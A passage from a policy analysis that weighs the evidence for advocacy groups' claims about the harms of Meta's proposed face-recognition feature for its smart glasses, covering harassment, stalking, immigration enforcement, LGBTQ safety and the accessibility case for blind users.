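*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, is the most detailed recent study of bystanders. It surveyed 293 people as potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers. Each participant rated descriptions of six situations, including a street, a gym and a hospital, on seven-point scales. Bystanders were more concerned about privacy than wearers (averages of 5.07 and 4.59), and most concerned when strangers recorded in a gym (5.46) or a hospital (5.26). Bystanders' expectation of being asked for consent in advance was also significantly stronger than wearers' willingness to ask.

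Between 65% and 90% of the bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something about the camera. Most often they would avoid it, and at most 13% in any situation would complain to the authorities. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought the recording light was sufficient.

The participants were responding to imagined encounters, and people often do less than they say they would. The researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists, and over 80% of the participants had a degree. The situations also involved recording, not glasses that announce a stranger's name. If anything, the results should underestimate concern about Name Tag, but the survey did not test this.

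Security.org found that 72% of US adults were at least somewhat worried about someone secretly recording them in public. Even more were concerned about face recognition in the glasses, including 80% of women and 70% of men. Voters' approval of face recognition seems to depend on who uses it. Morning Consult (2025) polled 2,202 registered voters and found that 37% approved of its use by social media companies, while government uses drew more approval.

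None of this shows that the public wants what the April groups want. In the Security.org survey, 85% favoured a law requiring a visible signal during recording, the kind of incremental safeguard that the groups dismissed. In the Chinese study, 72% of bystanders wanted a sound alert. People who want better warnings may still prefer a ban on face recognition, but neither result shows that they do. Meta has also sought public views in forums held with Stanford University for 300 Americans and 250 Indians. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants most strongly supported giving users control over when their devices capture data. That finding concerns the wearer's choices, and the same people might answer differently as bystanders.

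### Whether people speak, search and worship less

The claim about anonymity implies that face recognition would have a chilling effect, which *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) defines as withholding or falsifying what one says for fear of repercussions. Kaplan explains how face recognition could do this without anybody making a threat. If the authorities can list everyone at a protest or a religious service, people know they could suffer later for attending, and some will stay at home. He calls this "implicit intimidation" and argues that it harms society as a whole, because a democracy cannot represent views that people are afraid to express.

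Some evidence supports him. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) recounts that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell significantly as soon as the public learned, in June 2013, how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Something else could have caused the drop, but the timing makes coincidence less likely. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a 2013 survey by the PEN American Center found that writers avoided sensitive topics in response to government surveillance. It also quotes a Brooklyn imam who said that some people prayed at home because of a police camera outside the mosque.

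The evidence for this common claim is thin. *Self-Censorship Under Law* found very little large-scale research on how self-censorship changes political discussion online, and Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) say there is limited research on how surveillance at protests affects activists. All these examples also involve governments, which can arrest people, and Kaplan's argument depends on the state's much greater power over its citizens. An ordinary wearer has no such power, so the effect might be weaker. But someone leaving a support group may fear a colleague who owns the glasses more than they fear the police.

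In the only direct figure for smart glasses, just 8% of US adults told Security.org that the glasses had changed how they behave in public, though the share was 15% among those under 30. Some described dressing more conservatively or wearing masks in crowds. If the sample is representative, 8% is about 21 million adults, even though only about 5% of adults own the glasses and Meta's do not identify anyone. The figure neither confirms nor refutes the prediction about Name Tag, but it suggests that most people carry on as before even when they are worried.

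### Harmless uses

The argument would also forbid uses that seem harmless, such as glasses that remind a wearer of the name of a colleague who has agreed to it. The most direct reply is in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, where Hartzog and his co-author call for a complete ban because even benign uses get people used to the technology and make dangerous uses easier to introduce. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that legislators respond to large invasions of privacy but ignore small, frequent ones, including those from cameras in glasses, so surveillance gradually becomes normal.

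The coalition's argument depends on this prediction, which is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned about privacy, as the theory would suggest, but bystanders' concern did not vary with familiarity. The survey did not follow people over time as they got used to the glasses. As the glasses have spread, some schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have begun to ban them, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). Facebook withdrew face recognition after about ten years, even though it had become routine for many users.

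Kaplan argues that a practice that exposes people to a risk of harm is just only if it serves a good purpose, no less risky method would achieve that purpose, and the risk is proportionate to the benefit. A harmless use, such as a reminder about a consenting colleague, might pass this test, but a search of every public Instagram account almost certainly would not. He adds that if governments are unlikely to keep people's identities separate from what their cameras record, it would be prudent to ban governments from combining cameras with face recognition at all. By the same reasoning, the April groups could accept that a harmless version is possible and still oppose it, on the ground that Meta is unlikely to keep it harmless. That position is more defensible than the claim that no safeguard could ever work.

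## The dangers claimed for abuse survivors, immigrants and others, and the evidence

The April groups argued that Name Tag would threaten everyone, but that the threat would be far greater for survivors of domestic violence, women and children, immigrants, LGBTQ people, religious minorities and people of colour. "These are not edge cases or hypothetical harms," they wrote. In the press release on the ACLU of Massachusetts site, Cody Venzke, a senior lawyer at the ACLU, called the dangers real, "as we have seen from the deployment of facial recognition in other contexts".

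That is an inference, and its strength depends on the context. It is stronger for men who secretly film women with smart glasses, because they already do most of what the groups fear from Name Tag. It is weaker for immigration agents, who use a government phone app, search a different gallery and have powers that ordinary wearers lack. The dangers also depend on whom the glasses could name. If they recognised only people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, most of these dangers would shrink or disappear, so the groups' case applies mainly to the wider option of searching public accounts.

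### Abuse survivors and stalking victims

Two British domestic abuse charities, Refuge and Women's Aid, criticised the plan a week after the Times article. In The Independent's *Meta’s plans for AI facial recognition smart glasses*, Emma Pickering, who leads Refuge's team on technology-facilitated abuse, called the plan a "direct and serious risk" to survivors. She said instant identification could enable abusers "to locate and track them".

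An abusive former partner already knows the survivor's face and name, so glasses that named her when he looked at her would often tell him nothing. They could still help him in less direct ways:

- She has moved away and changed her name. If he happens to see her, the glasses could give him the new name from a public account, and he could use it to look for her address or employer.
- A neighbour in her new town wears the glasses, which match her face to an old account under her former name. The neighbour means no harm but may repeat the name or look it up, and the news could reach someone who knows the abuser.
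- She is in a crowd where he would have missed her. Glasses that check every face could alert him.
- He sees her with someone he doesn't know, such as a new partner or a shelter worker. With that person's name, he could find a home or workplace that leads to her.

Of these, the alert in a crowd is the closest to something that already works. The researcher EFF described added a face to the app's database by hand, and the glasses then detected it. Few customers could have done that, and Meta might never let wearers add a face from an old photograph. If it did, a former partner would usually have plenty of photographs to use.

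The glasses can recognise only someone in front of them, so they could not track a person in the usual sense. To follow a survivor around a city, an abuser would need sightings from many other wearers, and nobody has reported that Meta planned to share these. A Bluetooth tracker hidden in her bag, or access to her phone's location, would work much better, since either can show him where she is from miles away. But the glasses would leave nothing for her to find, whereas she might find a tracker, and both iPhones and Android phones can warn her that an unknown one is moving with her.

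Facial recognition would help a stalker who is a stranger more than one who is a former partner, because the stranger starts with only a face. If he becomes fixated on a woman he sees on his train, he currently has to follow her or talk to her to learn who she is, and she may notice. If the glasses gave him her name, he could look her up at home.

Refuge has evidence that abusers adopt new consumer devices. In January 2026 it warned that they were increasingly using smart watches and rings to stalk, harass and coerce survivors. Referrals to its specialist team rose by 62%, from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025. But the referrals cover every kind of technology, and they would also rise if more victims and social workers learned of the team. The charity did not report how many cases involved smart glasses, if any did.

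The April groups overstated this evidence. They cited The Independent's article for the claim that "such technology is often used to perpetuate abuse and harassment". Pickering had said that survivors suffer technology-facilitated abuse every day, but said only that an identification feature could help abusers find them. There is good evidence that abusers misuse wearables, and it is reasonable to infer that some would misuse Name Tag. The idea that it would help them find someone who had moved away is conjecture.

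### Women and girls

The evidence on covert filming is much better, because it involves the same kind of glasses. In February 2026, CNN published *So-called ‘manfluencers’ are filming themselves trying to pick up women*, for which Tanno and Scatola interviewed several women whom strangers had filmed. The April groups cited this report.

One of them, Toluwa, exchanged numbers with a man in an airport lounge in Washington, DC, and later discovered that he posted videos of himself approaching women in airports. He sent her the footage he had taken of her and tried to persuade her to let him share it. He posted it without her explicit agreement, and it spread so widely that someone in a Washington market showed her the video and asked if she was the woman in it.

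A DJ who goes by Manic Muse gave her number to a man in a Texas grocery store and later suspected he had been wearing Meta glasses. She asked him not to post anything, but his video of her has had more than 23 million views. Anne-Marie, a British events organiser, found that a man had filmed her on holiday in Malta. Police in Malta and the UK told her they could do nothing, though Instagram and TikTok eventually removed the video. None of the women had seen a flashing light.

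A woman in London told the BBC that a man secretly filmed her, posted the video and later asked for payment to take it down, according to Macquarie University's *Meta is flooding the market with Kylie Jenner's AI glasses*. His request for payment is close to the blackmail the March groups warned about. Another woman, Zanjani, told The Independent she thought the man who filmed her was targeting drunk and vulnerable women to get a reaction.

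According to GMX, researchers at the University of Sydney examined 350 such videos that "pick-up" creators posted on Instagram between 2023 and 2026. About 60% showed potential harassment. In 43%, the women faced derogatory comments, identification or doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, adds that the harassment tended to be more severe when the recording device seemed more covert.

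The team studied creators who make this kind of video, so the percentages do not show how most owners behave. The link with covertness is also hard to interpret, since men who intend to behave worse may try harder to hide the camera. The 43% figure is the most relevant to Name Tag, but it combines insults with identification, so it is unclear how many of the women were identified.

Still, the study helps predict what Name Tag would add. The men approach women to get a phone number or an Instagram handle, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). A woman can now refuse to give either. If the glasses searched public Instagram accounts, the man could get her name, and probably her account, whether or not she spoke to him. He could then keep contacting her after she walked away, or publish her name with the video. This is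 a small inference from what these men already do.

Meta told CNN that "small numbers of users" misuse the glasses. Hong reports that Instagram has disabled several accounts that gained millions of followers with footage from the glasses. But almost a month after Meta announced it would fight such videos, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media easily found "pages and pages" of them.

There is little data on how many owners secretly film people. Information Age describes an Australian survey of more than 1,000 adults in which 17% of smart glasses owners admitted recording people without consent or recording in prohibited places. That figure combines two kinds of misconduct. The sample also differs greatly from the general population, since 58.6% of participants owned smart glasses. However, owners have little reason to invent such admissions. If only 3% of the 7 million pairs EssilorLuxottica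 sold in 2025 went to people who secretly film others, that would be 210,000 pairs.

For their claims about girls, the April groups relied on a Washington Post article from August 2025, which they say describes teenage girls "already frightened by classmates wearing Meta glasses in school". That fear is itself a harm, but it does not show that the classmates filmed or identified anyone. In Monash University's *Monash experts*, the education lecturer Stephanie Wescott argues that the glasses could expand the harassment that girls already face at school, because they make covert recording easier to do and harder to detect. She is describing a possible harm, and her concern is more with the camera than with face recognition.

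Some schools have banned the glasses, but the bans provide little evidence about Name Tag. *Meta smart glasses* (Constantin, 2026) found that schools, cinemas and ICE were restricting the glasses for unrelated reasons, and that the cinemas' rule dated from 2014.

Some of the other dangers that campaigners attribute to face recognition come from the camera alone. UltraViolet warns that former partners could use the glasses to film sexual acts for revenge porn, and lists sexual deepfakes among its scenarios. Both are serious, but they are possible with the glasses on sale now and would remain so if Meta abandoned Name Tag.

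### Immigrants and protesters

The April groups wrote that immigration agents could use Name Tag to automate the targeting of Latino, Asian and Black immigrants, and to watch protesters and government critics. They cited 404 Media's *A CBP Agent Wore Meta Smart Glasses to an Immigration Raid*, published in August 2025. The site verified photos and videos of an agent wearing the glasses at a raid outside a Home Depot in Los Angeles on 30 June. It could not confirm that he had recorded anything, and Meta had no contract with CBP. He may have been using them as sunglasses, which Biometric Update considered the most benign explanation.

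Stronger evidence came later in 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta’s Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, which describes images of an agent at another raid with the recording light clearly on. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both ICE and CBP, bans officers from recording with personal devices. In March 2026, The Independent's *Immigration agents wearing Meta’s AI glasses is a huge red flag* reported that DHS agents had worn the glasses in six states. So the Los Angeles agent was not an isolated case, though 404 Media had at first thought he probably was.

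In August 2026, ICE told all its employees not to wear Meta glasses at work. It warned in a memo that the glasses could "unintentionally capture, record, or transmit sensitive information", according to Engadget's *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns*. The memo may not change much, since agents wore the glasses even though DHS says it has always barred personal body-worn cameras.

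ICE and CBP already have a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, so these agents did not need Meta to recognise faces. An agent photographs someone with a phone, and the app searches government galleries for a match. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have used them while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. The ACLU of Wisconsin lists passport and visa records and state driver's licence photos among the sources.

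ICE gives people no opportunity to decline a scan, according to a DHS privacy document collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The agency keeps the photographs for 15 years, even if they match nobody, and agents may scan people of any citizenship. Fortune (2026) reports that DHS classified the app as "high-risk" and first deployed it without the privacy assessments required by law. In November 2025, civil liberties groups wrote to the department's chief privacy officer about the app, in a letter that EPIC (2025) published. Illinois has since made the app central to the biometric allegations in a lawsuit over the conduct of federal agents, according to Biometric Update.

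So the harm that the April groups described is already happening to some extent, by other means. The most obvious thing Meta's glasses could add is secrecy. As Fortune notes, an agent has to hold up a phone to use Mobile Fortify, which occupies a hand and which people can see. An agent wearing ordinary-looking glasses could scan a crowd and identify people without their knowledge. If the glasses were his own, his employer might have no record of the search.

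Meta's gallery might also include people who are missing from the government's. Someone who crossed the border without meeting an official, and has never had a visa or a driver's licence, may not be in federal databases but may have a public Instagram account. A match to that account would not reveal his immigration status, but it could give an agent his name, and the account might show where he works and who his friends are. For most other people, a government gallery with 1.2 billion images would be more useful to an agent than Meta's.

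Civilians would gain the most from Name Tag, because they have no access to Mobile Fortify. Someone who wanted to report neighbours or protesters to ICE could use Name Tag to learn their names. Political influencers already film protesters with Meta glasses. One of them, Higby, said that two protesters he filmed outside a vigil for Charlie Kirk punched him and destroyed his glasses, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. If he could also have broadcast their names, the protesters would have had more to fear than an embarrassing video. Nobody has documented a case of someone filming protesters with smart glasses and broadcasting their names.

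DHS may soon have its own smart glasses. It asked for $7.5 million for the 2027 fiscal year for a programme that includes an "operational prototype of smart glasses" to identify people in the country illegally, according to Biometric Update's *ICE smart glasses plan points to broader DHS push*. The glasses would supplement Mobile Fortify. Klippenstein, who first reported the plan in *ICE Glasses*, wrote that they would identify people from a distance and might use their gait as well as their faces. According to Biometric Update, a DHS spokesperson said the department had not yet committed any federal money. Senator Markey's office published a letter calling on DHS to abandon the idea.

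If DHS goes ahead, its agents will have most of what the April groups feared from Name Tag, with a better gallery of faces, whatever Meta decides. That weakens the claim that stopping Name Tag would protect immigrants from the government, but it doesn't affect the argument about civilians.

### Getting round the Fourth Amendment

The April groups also wrote that the police could co-opt the feature, "circumventing the Fourth Amendment", but they did not explain how. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The police usually need a warrant to search a home or a phone, and specific grounds for suspicion to stop a person in the street. Glasses like these might weaken that protection in two main ways.

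One danger is that an officer could learn a name without stopping anybody. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court held that, without reasonable suspicion of a crime, officers may not detain people just to make them identify themselves. A pedestrian not suspected of anything can therefore walk on without giving a name, but glasses could identify him as he passed. A court might well decide that this was not a "search" at all, because the Supreme Court has long taken the view that people cannot expect to keep private what they constantly show in public, such as their faces. But Mobile Fortify raises the same problem, and an officer gains no legal advantage by using Meta's product, because the Fourth Amendment applies to him while he is on duty, whoever owns the glasses.

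The police could also get the information from someone else. The amendment restricts the government, not private citizens, so it would generally not apply if a wearer identified protesters on her own initiative and sent the police a list. It would apply if the police had asked her to do it. Courts have also given people less protection for information they voluntarily share with a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the Supreme Court required a warrant for detailed records of where a person's phone had been. A log of every place where Meta's glasses had recognised someone would be similar, and a bystander would have a stronger argument than a phone customer because he never agreed to share anything.

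"Circumventing" fairly describes what a helpful civilian could do, but it is much less certain that the word applies to records Meta might hold. Nobody has reported that Meta planned a central log of sightings, though the super sensing project's record of a wearer's day could come close to one. In either case, the higher error rates the groups cited for Black and East Asian faces would add to the danger, because the police would sometimes act on the wrong name.

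### LGBTQ people and the GLAAD figures

A wearer who sees a man who has not come out leaving a gay bar could learn his name and tell his family or employer. Trans women face a further risk, because the glasses might match a woman's face to an old account under her former name. Neither coalition cited a case in which face recognition had outed anyone.

The April groups instead cited figures from GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy organisation. They wrote that queer and trans people had faced a "dramatic increase in hate crime incidents in 2024", with at least 84 injuries and 10 deaths, and that over half of the incidents targeted transgender and non-binary people.

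The injuries, the deaths and the share are correct, but the "dramatic increase" is not. GLAAD (2025) counted 932 incidents between May 2024 and May 2025, which was 20% fewer than a year earlier. Incidents that targeted transgender and gender non-conforming people did rise, by 14%, to 485. It is possible to work out the rest from these figures, allowing for rounding:

| Incidents | 2023–24 (implied) | 2024–25 | Change |
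|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting trans and gender non-conforming people | about 425 | 485 | up 14% |
| All others | about 740 | 447 | down about 40% |
| Total | about 1,165 | 932 | down 20% |

The groups seem to have applied the trend for trans people to everyone. The table also doesn't show that most of the 84 injuries and 10 deaths resulted from anti-trans attacks. GLAAD attributed at least 26 of the injuries and one of the deaths to anti-trans hate.

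The term "hate crime" is also inaccurate, because GLAAD says its tracker includes "both criminal and non-criminal expressions of hate", such as protests at drag shows. According to its press release, another 208 of the incidents targeted Pride flags and other symbols, and identifying a person would play little part in most of those. GLAAD collects incidents from victims, the media, partner groups and the police, so its totals also depend on what those sources report.

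Later figures are closer to the groups' description. GLAAD counted more than 1,000 incidents in 2025, according to EDGE Media Network's *GLAAD Report Documents Over 1,000 Anti-LGBTQ+ Incidents in 2025*. GCN's *2025 was one of the "most dangerous years on record"* reports that 532 of these targeted transgender and gender non-conforming people, 10% more than in the previous count. The Williams Institute's *Hate Crimes and Violence Against Transgender People in California and the US* (2026) found that reported anti-trans hate crimes in California rose from 13 in 1999 to 73 in 2024. Some of that rise may be due to better reporting.

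Many people are hostile to LGBTQ people, and some are violent. But GLAAD's announcements do not mention smart glasses or explain how attackers found their victims. Estimating how much Name Tag would add to the danger requires knowing how often a would-be attacker lacks only the victim's name. For example, someone would need a name to out a stranger, but not to shout abuse at a couple holding hands.

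The groups also cited a survey of 7,000 people by GLAAD and UltraViolet. In it, 75% of LGBTQ respondents said harmful content had increased since January 2025, when Meta relaxed its policy on hate speech. That may be a reason to doubt how well Meta protects LGBTQ users of its platforms, but it is not evidence about the glasses.

### Religious minorities, children and clinic patients

The April groups covered religious minorities and people of colour in a single sentence, warning of "similar threats of violence and harassment" without citing a source. They referred to *visible* religious minorities, but a bigot can already pick out a woman in a hijab without knowing who she is. Her name would help him if he later wanted to harass her online or find her home. The feature might make more difference to people whose religion is not visible, because someone wearing the glasses could identify them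 as they left a mosque or a synagogue.

The March groups warned of "child abusers", and the April groups wrote that abusers could use Name Tag to "identify, track, and harm children". In one of UltraViolet's scenarios, someone secretly records and identifies children at a playground. Instagram does not allow children under 13 to have accounts, so a search of public accounts would seldom identify a young child directly. But it could identify the parent next to the child, and many parents post their children's names and photographs. Teenagers are more likely to have their own accounts, although Instagram makes younger teenagers' accounts private by default. Neither coalition described a case where anyone had used face recognition to find a child.

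No documented case supports the prediction about clinics either, but it requires fewer assumptions. An abuser would have to search for a survivor who has moved away, while opponents of abortion who stand outside clinics already know where to find patients and lack only their names. With even some of those names, they could contact the patients, tell their families or publish a list. It is hard to know how many opponents would do this.

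### Which claims have the best evidence

The table lists the claims from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Claim | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Men would use the feature to harass women they approach | Women's accounts and the Sydney study of 350 videos, all involving smart glasses | A case in which the man used face recognition |
| Immigration agents would use it on immigrants and protesters | Agents' use of Mobile Fortify, and sightings of agents in Meta glasses in six states | A strong reason for agents to prefer Meta's gallery to the government's |
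| Abusers and stalkers would use it to find victims | Refuge's warnings about other wearables and its rising referrals | A case involving smart glasses, or a way to find someone out of the wearer's sight |
| It would expose LGBTQ people to violence or outing | GLAAD's counts of incidents | Any link between the incidents and face recognition |
| It would endanger clinic patients, religious minorities and children | Plausible scenarios, most of all for clinics | Any documented case |

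A ranking by severity would place abuse survivors higher than third, because an abuser who found a survivor might kill her. A regulator could reasonably worry more about that risk than about a larger number of unwanted messages.

Name Tag has no record of harm because Meta never released it. The same is true of any product before launch, so this counts neither for nor against the feature, but it does mean the April groups were wrong to deny that the harms were hypothetical. They had better grounds for calling the harms "predictable", at least for the harassment of women. The abuse cases they asked Meta to disclose would help test the predictions about stalking and domestic violence, for which the public evidence on smart glasses is most limited relative to what is at stake.

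## The case for the feature from Meta and from advocates for blind people

Meta said little about the purpose of face recognition in its glasses until July 2026, when its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a version of it in an interview. He said that the top request Meta gets from blind people is for a way to know who is in the room with them. Some prominent advocates for blind people want this too. This is the best argument for Name Tag, and the April letter does not answer it. But the argument supports a much narrower feature than the wider option reported in February.

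### What Meta has said

Meta's reasons in February were general. According to the Oman Observer reprint, it told the Times that it was building products to help people "connect and enrich their lives" and that it often heard about interest in this feature. In April it added the point about competitors, in a statement that Engadget's *Meta warned by dozens of organizations* also quotes.

Meta did not name the competitors. Several smaller companies have sold devices that recognise faces for blind people, but those devices search only faces that the user has added. If Meta meant these, the comparison would justify a feature with the same restriction, not a search of public Instagram accounts. Meta also ignored the difference in scale. By Omdia's count, it ships about four in five of the world's smart glasses, so a feature on its glasses would reach far more bystanders than the same feature on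 a specialist device.

In June, after WIRED found the code, a spokesman said that Meta was not "building a central face database", according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*. In a July interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, reported by Social Media Today, Bosworth said that blind users were asking about "people I know", not a global database. He said the feature Meta might build would recognise only people whom the wearer had met in person while wearing the glasses, and would keep the data encrypted on the wearer's device.

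People could enter this gallery by introducing themselves, or the wearer could add them by telling the glasses, "okay, this is David, remember this person." In the second case, David would not have to agree and might not know. A connection on Instagram would not be enough to add someone, so the gallery would be smaller than either of those the Times described, though it might not stay that small.

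### The commercial reasons

Bosworth presented the feature as useful to people with and without disabilities. "You'd use it," he told Thompson. "I'd use it." Nearly everyone has difficulty placing someone they have met before, which Meta calls "the cocktail party problem".

That fits the account of the Times's sources, who said Zuckerberg wanted to set the glasses apart from rivals and make the assistant more useful. Competition has grown since February. Google, Samsung and Amazon have all announced smart glasses and Apple is reportedly developing several pairs, according to Road to VR. Snap launched its own in the summer of 2026.

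The first motive is somewhat at odds with Meta's April statement, since a feature that competitors already sell would do little to distinguish Meta's glasses. Meta may have had different competitors in mind each time. A small maker of aids for blind people can offer face recognition without threatening Meta's sales, but Meta might well want to offer it before Google does.

Face recognition would make the assistant more useful by letting it connect stored information to the person in view. Bosworth said that people with brain injuries want to know "what's my history with this person?" To answer that, the glasses would need notes on earlier meetings as well as a name and a faceprint. Tom's Guide's *Meta files patent for AI facial recognition glasses* reports that Meta has also filed a patent for glasses that identify people nearby and record automatically. That goes well beyond telling a blind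 person who is in the room, though companies patent many things that they never sell.

This gives Meta reasons to want a wider feature than blind people need, but it doesn't make the accessibility case false. Many products that help disabled people make money from everyone else, and a large market is one reason the glasses cost so much less than specialist devices.

### What blind people would gain

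A sighted guest at a party can see within seconds who is there. She can go over to a friend, avoid a former boss, or change the subject when the person she is talking about walks in. A blind guest has to rely on voices and on what other people tell him. He may never learn that a friend who said nothing was standing two metres away. Someone can leave mid-conversation without his noticing, and in a noisy room he may not pick out even a familiar voice. He often has to wait for others to approach him, then work out who they are while pretending he already knows.

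An aid that named the people a blind person knows would give that person information that sighted friends already have. This is a strong reply to the privacy argument. The coalition worries that strangers will learn who you are, but people at a party expect their acquaintances to recognise them. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a blind person who uses glasses to recognise an acquaintance breaks no more norms than a sighted person who does so by eye.

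Facial recognition could also protect blind people. If a blind woman's abusive former partner enters a room silently, she cannot see him and leave. Glasses that recognised him could warn her, but only if she could store his face without his permission. A rule requiring consent from everyone whose face is stored would therefore prevent one of the feature's most valuable uses.

Two advocates for blind people backed the idea in the Times article. Mike Buckley, chief executive of Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, said he had talked with Meta "for a year" about glasses that recognise faces. He called the technology "so important and powerful for this group of humans". Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, did not know of a specific plan to offer the feature at his group's conference in July 2026 but said he would support one.

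Buckley's company, Be My Eyes, has an interest in the glasses because it partners with Meta on a feature that lets blind wearers call a volunteer. He may still be right about what blind people want, but Riccobono's support is probably better evidence, because his organisation does not seem reluctant to criticise Meta. At its July convention, the National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed a resolution on "Ongoing Facebook Accessibility Defects".

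Bosworth gave no figures for his claim that the feature is blind users' "number one request", but it is plausible, and even opponents of the plan accept part of it. In their March letter, which Senator Markey's office published, the three Democratic senators conceded that face recognition "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users" before turning to Meta's record on privacy.

Blind people already get a lot from the glasses without facial recognition. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) quotes Donald Overton, an army veteran who lost his sight in Iraq. He uses the glasses to get through airports and read menus, and no longer carries a backpack full of assistive devices. In CBS News' *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*, Emeline Lakrout, a legally blind climber and marathon runner, said the glasses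 save her time and leave her less tired.

These accounts are evidence that the camera and the assistant are useful, but not that Name Tag would be. Someone can value the glasses and still oppose face recognition in them. Consumer Reports signed the March letter, but it also asked Lachi, a legally blind recording artist, to try the glasses as a navigation aid, which it describes in *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*. The accounts do show that many of the people who would benefit from Name Tag already own the glasses.

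### Memory loss and face blindness

Bosworth also described a veterans' group that works with people who have had traumatic brain injuries. Many struggle with memory, and he said that knowing whom they are talking to was "a top ask for them". People with face blindness, or prosopagnosia, see faces clearly but cannot reliably recognise them, sometimes including those of close family. They rely on clues such as hair, voice and gait instead, so they can fail to recognise a friend who has a new haircut. About 2% of people may have the condition, though estimates vary with the definition.

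The version Bosworth described would suit people who are blind or have face blindness better than people with severe memory loss. Blind and face-blind users could add people as they introduced themselves. Someone with severe memory loss might forget to do so, and the people she most needs help recognizing may be old friends from before her injury. A relative would have to introduce them all again or add them from photographs, an option Bosworth did not mention. Mistakes would also be more dangerous for people with memory loss. A blind person who hears the wrong name can often tell from the voice, but someone with dementia might trust a stranger because the glasses misidentified him as her nephew.

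A wearable camera can help memory without recognising anybody. In *The use of a wearable camera, SenseCam, as a pictorial diary* (2007), Berry and colleagues gave a woman with severe memory impairment a camera that automatically took several hundred pictures a day. After reviewing the pictures, she could recall about 80% of recent events, compared with about 49% when she used a written diary. She still remembered events months later. The study involved only one patient and tested her memory of events rather than names. The result supports a feature closer to super sensing than to Name Tag. Such a feature would raise a different privacy problem, because the camera stored pictures of everyone she met.

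### How existing aids work

Blind people have been able to buy or download face recognition for years. Microsoft's free phone app Seeing AI, released in 2017, can recognise people whom the user has added. So could the OrCam MyEye, a small camera that attaches to an ordinary pair of glasses, and the company Envision has offered the function on glasses that speak to the wearer. The details vary, but enrolment, the process of adding someone to the gallery, generally works like this:

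1. The user points the camera at the person, who usually has to stand still and face it, and takes one or more pictures.
2. The user types or says the person's name.
3. The software computes a faceprint from the pictures and stores it with the name.
4. When a face later comes into view, the software compares it with the stored faceprints and speaks the name if one is close enough.

A person who has to pose for pictures to be enrolled will normally know about it and can refuse. This protection comes from the awkwardness of the procedure, not from any rule. Glasses that could enrol someone during an ordinary conversation would be easier to use but would remove some of that protection.

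Facebook tested a different approach in *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments* (2018), for which Zhao, Wu and colleagues built a Messenger bot that recognised a user's friends through the phone's camera. The bot relied on photographs in which people had already tagged those friends, so users did not have to enrol anyone. Six visually impaired people tried it in daily life and kept diaries. Most found it helpful, but they complained that it was inaccurate and that the camera was hard to aim.

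A study of six people cannot show how well such aids work in general, and its software is now old. But it suggests that glasses might be better than a phone because they point wherever the wearer's head points. Glasses also leave the hands free. In Altium's *Smart Glasses Meet AI*, a developer of glasses for blind people says that a user may have a cane in one hand and a guide dog in the other, which makes it hard to hold up a phone. Meta's glasses can also be cheaper than specialist devices, which have often cost thousands of dollars. The updated Ray-Ban Meta started at $379.

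A small gallery also makes the technical problem much easier, because the chance of a false match grows with the number of people enrolled. Suppose a blind wearer walks into a room of 30 strangers, and the designers want at most a 1% chance that the glasses will misidentify any of them. If 60 people are enrolled, and comparisons are independent as before, the false match rate per comparison can be as high as about 1 in 180,000. With 10 million people enrolled, it can be no higher than about 1 in 30 billion. With the small gallery, the glasses could therefore accept weaker matches and miss fewer friends who were looking away or standing in poor light.

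So blind users would lose little if Meta gave up the search of public accounts, and they would probably get a more reliable aid. A sighted person can, for example, recognise a famous actor or a local politician she has never met, and Bosworth's version would not let a blind person do this. But sighted people cannot name an ordinary stranger by looking at him, so a demand for equal access does not extend to identifying strangers.

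### Whether a ban should make an exception

The first commitment in the April letter would rule out even the version Bosworth described. The letter does not mention blind people, although it asks Meta to consult "affected communities" before putting biometric identification into consumer devices. The March list includes one disability group, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network.

When Facebook shut down face recognition in 2021, it announced that its automatic photo descriptions for blind users would no longer name the people pictured. The April groups cited that announcement as evidence of growing concern about the technology, but did not discuss what blind users had lost.

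The groups could reply, correctly, that blind people have other aids, and the commitment would not affect those aids because it applies only to Meta. It might even allow one on Meta's glasses. *The strongest argument for smart glasses is accessibility* reported in 2025 that Meta was opening the glasses to outside developers, and that Microsoft was working on a version of Seeing AI for them. HumanWare, an assistive technology company that EssilorLuxottica owns, planned to use the same tools to help blind wearers find their way. Neither plan necessarily includes face recognition. If one did, Meta could say that it had not released the feature itself, though the groups would probably not be satisfied if any wearer could install it.

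A better reply is that an exception would be hard to enforce. If Meta only asked wearers whether they were blind, a stalker could say yes. If it asked for proof, it would have to collect sensitive information about its customers' health, and some people who needed the feature would not bother to apply. Other services face the same problem. The US national library service that lends audio and braille books requires a professional, such as a doctor or a librarian, to certify that an applicant is eligible. An independent organisation could do the same for the glasses, so that Meta would never see the medical details. Certified users might still misuse their glasses or lend them to someone else, but there would be far fewer certified users than owners of Meta glasses.

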